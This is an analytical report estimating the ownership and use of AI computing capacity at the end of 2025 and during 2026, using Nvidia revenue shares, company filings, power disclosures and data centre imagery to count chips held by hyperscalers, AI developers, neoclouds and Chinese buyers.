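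The Abilene campus provides another check on Oracle's share. A share of 7–8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene had about 250,000 H100e installed by that September. It is plausible that about half of Oracle's purchases went to its largest project, which was built for its largest customer.

### From revenue shares to chips

A company with 21% of Nvidia's revenue has slightly more than 21% of the chips if it pays less than other customers. According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers get their Hopper and Blackwell servers about 5–10% cheaper than neoclouds. Suppose that hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, while everyone else pays the full price p. The average price is then:

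average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

Dividing this by the hyperscalers' price, p(1 − d), gives the number of chips they get per dollar compared with an average customer:

(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers are half the market and get a 5% discount, the average price divided by the hyperscalers' price is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. With a 10% discount, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3–6%, so 50% of the revenue corresponds to 51–53% of the chips. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares.

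### Chips from other designers

Through the end of 2025, Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, because it knows of no completed sales to anyone else.

A dataset that keeps assigning every TPU to Google would miss one of the largest new owners, Anthropic, which ordered $21 billion worth of the newest TPU model in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom, which sells the chips, spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPU computing for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to about 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the year's expected TPU production. At 2.3 H100e per chip, that is about 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025.

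There is less evidence about who owns AMD's chips. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of the MI300X chips, AMD's main AI chip in 2024, while Microsoft bought 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats these as high-end estimates and extends them to 2025 with wide ranges, such as 30–60% for Meta.

For SpaceX's AI division, Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of the two Colossus sites instead of using revenue. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is about 550,000 H100e. Chips usually enter this count when a site starts running them, so the count lags behind purchases, whereas the hyperscalers' totals include chips still waiting to be installed.

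### How much the hyperscalers own

Google is the largest owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it held about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (90% range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Microsoft bought more than twice as much from Nvidia as Google did, but it has no in-house chip on the scale of the TPU. If Nvidia's chips account for about 13 million of the world's 20 million H100e, Microsoft's 21% share of them is just under 3 million.

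Epoch AI has published several figures for the five hyperscalers together:

- Around 60% is their share of Nvidia's chips alone. Including TPUs and Trainium, which belonged entirely to two of the five, makes their share of all AI chips higher.
- About two-thirds appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter as their share of all AI computing, up from about 60% at the start of 2024.
- 71% is the figure in Epoch AI's fuller analysis for the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The announcement of the dataset in April 2026 also put it at over 70%.

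The current figure is 71%. Epoch AI doesn't explain why this differs from two-thirds, but it looks like a revision of the underlying data, because the starting point also differs and both versions show a rise of roughly seven or eight percentage points.

Adding up the published components gives a rough test of the 71% figure for hyperscalers' share. If Nvidia supplies 65% of the world's AI computing and hyperscalers own 60% of that, their Nvidia chips make up 39% of the total. TPUs add nearly 20 points, Trainium about five and AMD's chips up to four, for a sum of about 67%. The inputs are rounded enough that 71% could still be right, but "about 70%" is probably the better figure to use.

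Taking 71%, the stock at the end of 2025 divides roughly as follows, with the last row as the remainder.

| Owner | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% |
| Chinese customers, official purchases | 1.0 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Other | 3.4 million | 17% |

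The table leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's in-house chips, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's, according to Epoch AI.

### China's official purchases and smuggled chips

Chinese companies' official purchases came to just over 5% of the world total, less than any top hyperscaler owned, and the share had been falling. The category covers companies based in mainland China and does not mean the Chinese government owns the chips.

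About 400,000 H100e of China's AI computing capacity is Nvidia hardware bought since 2022. Most of it is A800s, H800s and H20s, which Nvidia made for China, plus the 10–20% of A100s that Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers bought before the first export controls. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of China's AI computing during 2025. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to China because customers elsewhere can buy better American chips and the US government has warned that using Huawei's could bring penalties. It also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, which may be wrong.

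Nvidia has since begun official sales of a better chip, the H200, but they remain small. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that H200 sales to customers based in China were less than 1% of data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. That is under $900 million, or about 30,000 chips at 2024 prices.

The official figures exclude smuggling, which may well be larger than official Nvidia sales. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding these chips to official purchases would raise China's share of the world total from about 5% to between 7% and 13%.

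The known cases are consistent with the lower part of that range, but the top would require far more smuggling than they account for. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that smugglers shipped over 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. In 2026, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending China at least $500 million of Nvidia servers, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. At the prices Epoch AI uses, even $2.5 billion would buy only about 90,000 H100e in H100s, or 170,000 in B200s.

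Another case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The allegation is that its data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing ones may have gone to China. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reported on 25 November 2026 that US lawmakers and states were questioning whether Nvidia had skirted the export rules.

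The allegation, if true, would change the estimate of where some chips are but not of how many exist, because Nvidia had already recorded the sales. Epoch AI's default figures count these chips under Other. The hyperscalers' share would also stay the same, because Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips mostly went through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, and that none came from sales that Nvidia attributed to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. At the top of the smuggling range, nearly half of the Other category would belong to China.

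Chinese companies can also use chips without owning them. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, rents chips through Oracle's AI cloud, and Epoch AI counts those chips as Oracle's. As of early 2026, US export rules allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips located abroad.

### The "Other" group

No one has published a full breakdown of the "Other" category, which matters because a regulator would find these owners the hardest to list. Neoclouds other than CoreWeave may hold most of the chips in it. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

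Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources of its "sovereign AI" revenue. Neoclouds own many of the government-backed projects behind this revenue, so adding those projects to a separate estimate for neoclouds would count many chips twice.

The rest belongs to research laboratories and companies that buy their own servers. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, about a seventh of CoreWeave's total at the end of that year. Tesla runs most of its inference in its cars, on chips that this dataset does not count. US national laboratories hold many of AMD's MI300A chips, which AMD designed mainly for scientific computing.

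### Nvidia's own split of its customers

In May 2026, Nvidia began dividing its data centre revenue into two categories. Nvidia defines "Hyperscale" as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The other category, "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" (ACIE), covers everyone else, including neoclouds and government-backed projects.

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $60.1 billion from Hyperscale and $47.5 billion from ACIE, with ACIE up 195% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing. Nvidia's own documents support these numbers. The two categories add up to the $107.6 billion of data centre revenue in Nvidia's results, and an Nvidia table puts ACIE revenue at $16.1 billion for the same quarter of 2025, which implies growth of 195%.

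Growth of 195% sounds like a rush of chips away from the largest companies, but the comparison starts from an unusually low quarter.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale | ACIE | ACIE share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $15.6 billion | $15.1 billion | 49% |
| April 2025 | $22.3 billion | $16.9 billion | 43% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31% |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 32% |
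| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

ACIE's share was higher in late 2024 than it is now, but it rose from 39% over the four quarters to October 2025 to 42% over the next four. In August, Kress expected ACIE to drive most of the growth in the October quarter, but Hyperscale grew faster, by 23% compared with ACIE's 18%.

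In August 2026, Nvidia also moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and it revised the earlier quarters to match. The difference between the old and revised figures is that company's spending, which was $18 billion in fiscal 2026, or 9% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. The revision reduced ACIE's share for the quarter to January 2026 from 46% to 32%.

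Nvidia has not named the company. Benzinga (2026) reported that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management believes it is SpaceX, which has begun renting out its chips to other AI companies. The unnamed company's spending fits this reasonably well. It had spent about $16 billion with Nvidia through October 2025, which would buy roughly 700,000 H100e if 15% went to networking and the rest to H100s in 2024 and Blackwells in 2025. SpaceX's AI division had about 550,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, and some of the rest may still have been awaiting installation. The revenue shares fit less well. Munster put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, while the revised figures imply about 6% for the unnamed company.

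Nvidia's figures from before August provide a new check on Epoch AI's shares, which hold up well but may be a couple of points too high for 2025 (roughly Nvidia's fiscal 2026). Hyperscale made up 47% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in fiscal 2025 and 55% in fiscal 2026. Epoch AI applies its shares only to chips that Nvidia did not design for China, and US hyperscalers had no use for the China-only models, so the comparison should leave out revenue from the H20, one of those models. This raises Hyperscale's share to about 53% and 56%. Epoch AI's shares for the five companies add up to about 53% and 58%, and should be no higher than Hyperscale's because Nvidia's definition does not limit Hyperscale to five companies.

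How dispersed the split shows capacity to be depends on whether one counts owners or users. Kress said ACIE's growth came partly from hyperscalers buying capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. A neocloud may therefore own a new cluster while Microsoft decides what runs on it. The neoclouds that work with Nvidia expect to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. Nvidia has begun guaranteeing some neoclouds a minimum revenue by committing to pay for part of their capacity, in exchange for a share of what they earn above that minimum.

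Revenue is also an imperfect guide to the number of chips. Networking accounted for $15 billion of the $75 billion total in the quarter to April 2026, as Kress said in Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). If ACIE customers pay full price while hyperscalers get 5–10% off, ACIE customers account for 44% of the revenue but only 42–43% of the chips.

The split also leaves out every TPU and Trainium chip. Nvidia sold roughly 5 million H100e in the October quarter, so ACIE customers received a little over 2 million. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, most of them presumably to Google. About 30% of these 7 million H100e went to ACIE customers, and including Trainium would lower the percentage. Counting SpaceX and Anthropic among the owners other than the five hyperscalers would raise it. If SpaceX took 5% of Nvidia's sales and Anthropic received a quarter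 of its 1 gigawatt of TPUs, the share would be nearly 40%.

Owners other than the five hyperscalers held about 29% of the stock at the end of 2025. Sellers have probably delivered around 22 million H100e since then. If 30% of that went to these other owners, their share is about the same as it was, and if 40% did, it has risen to about 35%.

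## What operators and AI companies disclose

Sales data show roughly who bought the world's AI chips, but not how many are running or who uses them. A few cloud companies and AI developers publish figures that fill part of this gap, usually in megawatts of power or dollars spent on computing. Analysts can convert megawatts to H100e if they know which chips the power supplies, and dollars if they know what an hour of computing costs.

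### CoreWeave's chips and megawatts

CoreWeave is the easiest company to analyze because it published chip counts and power together in its March 2025 share filing.

| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |

During 2024 CoreWeave therefore added 197,000 chips and 290 MW:

290 MW ÷ 197,000 chips = 1,472 W per chip

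Epoch AI takes this figure as the power an installed H100 or H200 needs, because Hopper chips made up 95% of the Nvidia GPUs sold that year. Each chip's share of server power is 1,275 W, and multiplying by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment gives 1,454 W, which is almost the same. The match is also good evidence that CoreWeave reports IT power. If its megawatts covered the whole site at a PUE of 1.4, only 1,051 W per chip would be left for computing, less than the server alone uses.

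The figure of 1,472 W per H100 also fits 2023. If CoreWeave retired half of its 17,000 older chips that year, freeing 5 MW, it would have had 65 MW for new H100s, enough for about 44,200 of them. Its published chip counts imply 44,500.

For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which was 420, 470, 590 and 850 MW at the ends of the four quarters. To convert the 490 MW added that year into chips, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that installation took about one quarter early in the year and about five weeks by the end. Newer chips need more power, about 2,080 W for a B200 and 2,258 W for a B300. This gives about 247,000 added chips, with the computing power of 532,000 H100s (532,000 H100e). Adding the 249,000 chips from 2023 and 2024 brings the total running at the end of 2025 to about 497,000 chips, or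 781,000 H100e. CoreWeave owned 0.85 million H100e at that date, including about 70,000 H100e still waiting for power.

Epoch AI's 90% range for CoreWeave's running fleet, 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, looks too narrow because it doesn't allow for CoreWeave having bought a different mix of chips from Nvidia's overall sales mix. If all 490 MW of new power had gone to H100s, the total would be about 582,000 H100e, and if it had all gone to B200s, about 838,000. Neither extreme is plausible, but each ten-point change in Blackwell's share of the new power moves the total by about 26,000 H100e, enough to take an estimate from the middle of the range to outside it.

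CoreWeave's revenue provides a check on the estimated size of its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 or H200 rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell chip for $3, and that customers rent 80% of the available hours. At those rates, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The chip count therefore cannot be far off unless the assumed prices are wrong by a similar amount in the opposite direction. An estimate based on the power and computing capacity of the Abilene campus is 6% lower, at 734,000 H100e, but it relies on similar assumptions about power per chip.

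At the same prices, the chips CoreWeave was running at the end of 2025 would bring in about $2.0 billion a quarter, about the same as its actual revenue in the first quarter of 2026. CoreWeave was also adding chips during that quarter, so the assumed prices may be slightly high. It told investors that it expected to reach about 1.7 GW by the end of 2026. If it filled the additional 850 MW with Blackwell chips, it would have between 1.7 and 1.8 million H100e.

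CoreWeave also disclosed that two customers provided 45% and 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and that no other customer provided more than 10%. Epoch AI concludes that the two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, a hyperscaler and an AI developer provided about two-thirds of the largest neocloud's revenue, which a list of chip owners would not show.

### OpenAI's power and spending

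OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has directly disclosed its total power capacity over time. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, and it estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. It rents nearly all of this from cloud companies and mostly uses Nvidia chips, so the conversion resembles the one for CoreWeave:

H100e = IT power × H100e per megawatt

Epoch AI's model adjusts the 1.9 GW for rounding and possible errors, which gives a median of 1,950 MW. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix from about one quarter earlier. This implies roughly 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell by the end of 2025. Together, these 2.48 chips have the computing power of 4.01 H100s and need 4.24 kW, or 945 H100e per megawatt. Older A100s lower the average to about 890. Multiplying by 1,950 MW gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25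 to 2.19 million.

Much of the uncertainty comes from what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant facility power. If it meant facility power, the figure would imply just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

A separate estimate starts from what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025:

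H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (8,760 hours × price per H100e-hour)

Because spending was rising, the relevant rate is the one at the end of the year. If spending grew smoothly at 2.4 times a year, it would have reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by December 2025. Epoch AI's spending model gives a median of 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million), which at that rate implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. That median is 6% below the estimate from power. The close match is probably partly luck, because the two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Still, the methods use different data, and both give well over a million H100e for 2025.

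Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 offers a little more support. In it, Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of the Nvidia computing power sold by the end of 2025.

### Why Anthropic is less certain

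Anthropic has not published a comparable series. The main evidence for its capacity at the end of 2025 is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, and it may not have known the true figure.

Anthropic's fleet is also harder to convert because it mixes Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about 52% of the power, largely because Amazon built the Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic. Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e per megawatt, and the Nvidia chips and TPUs average about 977:

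(0.52 × 754) + (0.48 × 977) = 861 H100e per megawatt

The full model gives 865, and its median for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's share of the mix from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Uncertainty about total power, which the model puts between 1.0 and 1.9 GW, affects the estimate much more.

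Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, yet the memo gave it 74% as much power. If Anthropic's spending grew smoothly from $2.5 billion in 2024, it reached an annual rate of about $10.8 billion by December 2025. Renting 1.19 million H100e for that amount would mean paying about $1.03 per H100e-hour. The same calculation for OpenAI, with 1.74 million H100e, gives $1.60. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic could have afforded only about 770,000 H100e, below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

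Epoch AI suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's growth came mostly late in the year, because its TPUs and Trainium chips were much cheaper than Nvidia's, or because the two companies counted power or spending differently. Cheaper chips could plausibly explain much of the gap. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium at two Amazon campuses by the end of 2025, not counting any Nvidia chips or TPUs. A total near 1 million H100e therefore seems more likely than 770,000, but the memo's 1.4 GW may be somewhat high.

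The growth rate is even less certain. Epoch AI estimated the figure for the end of 2024, about 209,000 H100e, from spending because nobody has published a power figure for that date. The increase from there to 1.19 million is 5.7-fold in a year, but part of it may come from the change in method.

### Five developers and the rest of the world

Google and Meta own their chips and use them for many purposes, so their AI laboratories are harder still to measure. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 and assumes that 69% was running. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to Google Cloud. That half includes business customers' use of Google's Gemini models, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. It guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

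3.42 million × [(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%)] = 1.57 million H100e

The two guesses largely determine the result. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs and its products used about half of the 1.72 million H100e that Meta had running, and that systems for recommending posts and advertisements used the rest. This split is based partly on an analyst's offhand remark on a podcast.

Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025. They cover research and training as well as inference.

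| Developer | Median H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Data centre estimates |

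The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were running, assuming chips take one quarter to install. This agrees with Epoch AI's May 2026 conclusion that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's operational AI computing.

The share is closer to half if installation takes two quarters. Only 12 million H100e would then have been running, and 6.1 million is 51% of that. But a longer delay also means that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. Applying the low end of Epoch AI's operational shares to those two companies reduces the 6.1 million to about 5.6 million, or 47%.

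Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest. Likely uses include language models from smaller developers, openly available models run by companies, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

OpenAI and Anthropic have probably increased their share since then. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, that would pay for an average of 3.6 million H100e over the year. Rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026, and the higher price would reduce that average to 2.7 million. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year.

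### Models served through other companies' clouds

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without dealing with either company, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access through their own cloud services. The chips that process these requests could count towards the developer, the cloud company or both.

OpenAI and Anthropic account differently for the chips that cloud companies use to serve their models. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud and did not pay for the computing. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share of that revenue. Epoch AI therefore leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. At Epoch AI's high estimate of 25%, the chips would have added about 435,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic pays for the computing when a cloud company serves its models, records all the revenue, and then pays the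 cloud company a share. Its spending figures therefore include these chips.

For Anthropic the amount was probably smaller. It reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue. If that share was 20–40%, the sales came to $0.9–1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion and concludes that third-party services used about 10% of Anthropic's computing. This replaces its rougher estimate from May, which added about 25% for these services.

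If a regulator asked Amazon and Anthropic how much computing each uses to serve AI models, both could truthfully include the chips that serve Claude on Amazon's cloud, and the regulator would count them twice. If it asked Microsoft and OpenAI, the chips that serve OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud might not be counted at all. OpenAI could leave them out because it neither pays for nor controls them, and Microsoft could leave them out if the regulator asked only about Microsoft's own models. Assigning each chip to the company that operates the service would avoid both errors, but Anthropic's total would then no longer match its accounts.

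### Anthropic's share filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned share listing, gives official figures for costs that outsiders had mostly known from press reports. Anthropic has amended it several times, most recently on 17 November in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so some of the totals may still change.

Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that computing and infrastructure cost 160% of revenue in 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026. The second-quarter figure below comes from Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and the third-quarter figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors' (2026) *Anthropic, Amended*.

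| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | 55% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 58% |

If Anthropic's revenue was $4.5 billion, as the press reported, the 2025 percentage implies that it spent about $7.2 billion on computing. That is close to the $6.8 billion that press reports gave for its cloud spending, so an error in the press figure for cloud spending is unlikely to explain why Anthropic's spending looks so low for 1.4 GW.

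The third quarter allows a rough estimate for 2026. About $5.0 billion of the expense went on short-term computing, which Anthropic said costs significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. The other $4.9 billion would pay for about 1.4 million H100e at $1.60 an hour, or 2.1 million at $1.03. Anthropic has not disclosed the short-term price, but at an assumed $2 to $4 an hour, the $5.0 billion would add 0.6 to 1.1 million. The total is about 2.0 to 3.3 million H100e on average over the quarter, roughly two to three times the estimate for the end of 2025. It would be somewhat lower if the expense includes much besides chip rental. Anthropic would need about 4.3 million H100e to reach 5 GW by the end of 2026 at the efficiency of its 2025 fleet, so the outside forecasts require very fast growth in the last quarter, though expenses did rise 77% between the second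 and third quarters.

Only part of this capacity serves users. Less than a third of Anthropic's first-half computing bill went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Much larger sums in the filing concern future capacity. Anthropic had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not started by the end of June 2026, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. Its fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion over the same period. Some of the filing's measures overlap, so adding them up would count some amounts twice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's combined total as $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November. An amendment eight days later raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion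 Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

These commitments are a poor guide to installed capacity. Only $70.7 billion, or 8% of the total, falls due in the year after September 2026. About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total is conditional or terminable, for example because a supplier still has to find financing or a building. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic expects to pay only 2% of that amount by September 2027.

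Anthropic's IPO filing is more useful for identifying who supplies its computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that even if the company leaves the capacity unused, it owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Either side can end the SpaceX deals on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in early 2027, so more than a million H100e could conceivably change users within a few months.

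Anthropic is also starting to lease chips directly and have partners run them in dedicated buildings, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini reported that the lease payments total $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Leasing affects the ownership estimates because Anthropic may control TPUs that Broadcom or a financing company legally owns.

### Why companies publish power instead of chips

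Companies often know how much power they will have before they know which chips will use it. Anthropic told investors that it secures data centre capacity early and puts off larger commitments to chips. Global Data Center Hub noted that some of Anthropic's power and building contracts run for 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom run for five. A building can therefore outlast several generations of chips, and a company that announces a new site in gigawatts may not yet have chosen which chips to install there.

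Companies probably also report power instead of chip counts to keep information from competitors. A gigawatt of IT power can run about 680,000 H100s or 480,000 B200s, but the B200s provide almost 1.8 times as much computing capacity. A company that publishes only its power capacity therefore doesn't reveal how modern its fleet is, and competitors can't easily divide its spending by its number of chips to work out what it pays for each one. CoreWeave's reporting fits this explanation, since the company gave chip counts when it registered its shares but only megawatts in the quarterly results that followed.

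Announcements in gigawatts also tend to make companies look larger than they are, and counting them as installed capacity leads to large overestimates. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists Anthropic's agreements for up to 5 GW of Trainium from Amazon and about 3.5 GW of TPUs from Google and Broadcom. Together these are six times the 1.4 GW that Anthropic supposedly had at the end of 2025, but the TPUs are due to arrive only between 2027 and 2031.

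How much a company discloses depends heavily on whether it needs to persuade investors. CoreWeave's chip counts and Anthropic's computing bill come from share filings, and the estimate of Anthropic's power comes from a memo to OpenAI's investors. The share filings are more reliable than the memo because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in them. Google and Meta also publish detailed accounts, but they don't separate their AI laboratories from the rest of the business. The top of Epoch AI's range is 2.5 times the bottom for DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta's laboratory, compared with 1.7 times for OpenAI.

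Computing capacity outside the five developers is the least documented. Analysts mostly estimate it by subtracting the better-known companies from the world total, so any error in those companies' figures changes the remainder by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, if Anthropic had 770,000 H100e at the end of 2025 instead of 1.19 million, the remainder is 420,000 H100e larger, a difference equal to about half of what CoreWeave owned.

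## Counting data centres from imagery, permits and public records

Company accounts contain little information about capacity outside the leading AI developers, but the data centres that hold it are hard to hide. A large AI data centre needs local permits and gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Analysts can estimate a site's power from imagery, permits and other public records, and then estimate its computing capacity from its power.

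### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI finds most sites through news reports, company announcements and existing databases. It then looks for cooling units topped with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon campus in Indiana.

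Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to date land clearing and roofing. Counting fans takes commercial images with a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel. The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

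IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead, which lies between 1 and the site's peak PUE, allows for heat from power supplies and lighting.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates that they provide 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. This flow corresponds to 211.7 MW of cooling at the industry's standard 3 gallons per minute per cooling ton and 4,396 W per ton.

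Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI had only an indirect reference value, such as a chip count, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value, even after Epoch AI tuned the model on the reference data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true value should usually be between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

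Permits provide a second estimate. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air quality permit that lists how many they will install and how large each one is. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak power, but it is increasingly much lower at the largest AI sites, where counting generators would understate the site's power. Permits also describe plans that can change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

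The last step, converting megawatts to chips, is most reliable when a company has disclosed what it installed. Otherwise, Epoch AI assumes that a site contains whatever its owner was buying about a quarter earlier, and divides the IT power by the watts each chip needs. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of TPU v6e and v7. Site estimates made this way partly depend on the chip ownership estimates, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

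### Stargate Abilene

The Abilene campus is unusually easy to estimate because it has eight similar buildings and several companies have talked about it publicly. Epoch AI estimated the facility power per building from six sources of evidence, including the substations, chillers, gas turbines and Crusoe's reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power and 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building, or about 127,000 H100e.

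With the size of each building fairly certain, the main question is when each one started running. Epoch AI's current timeline is:

| Estimated date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | Completion date in a state filing |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Oracle's April statement, plus a month |
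| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Pace of earlier buildings |

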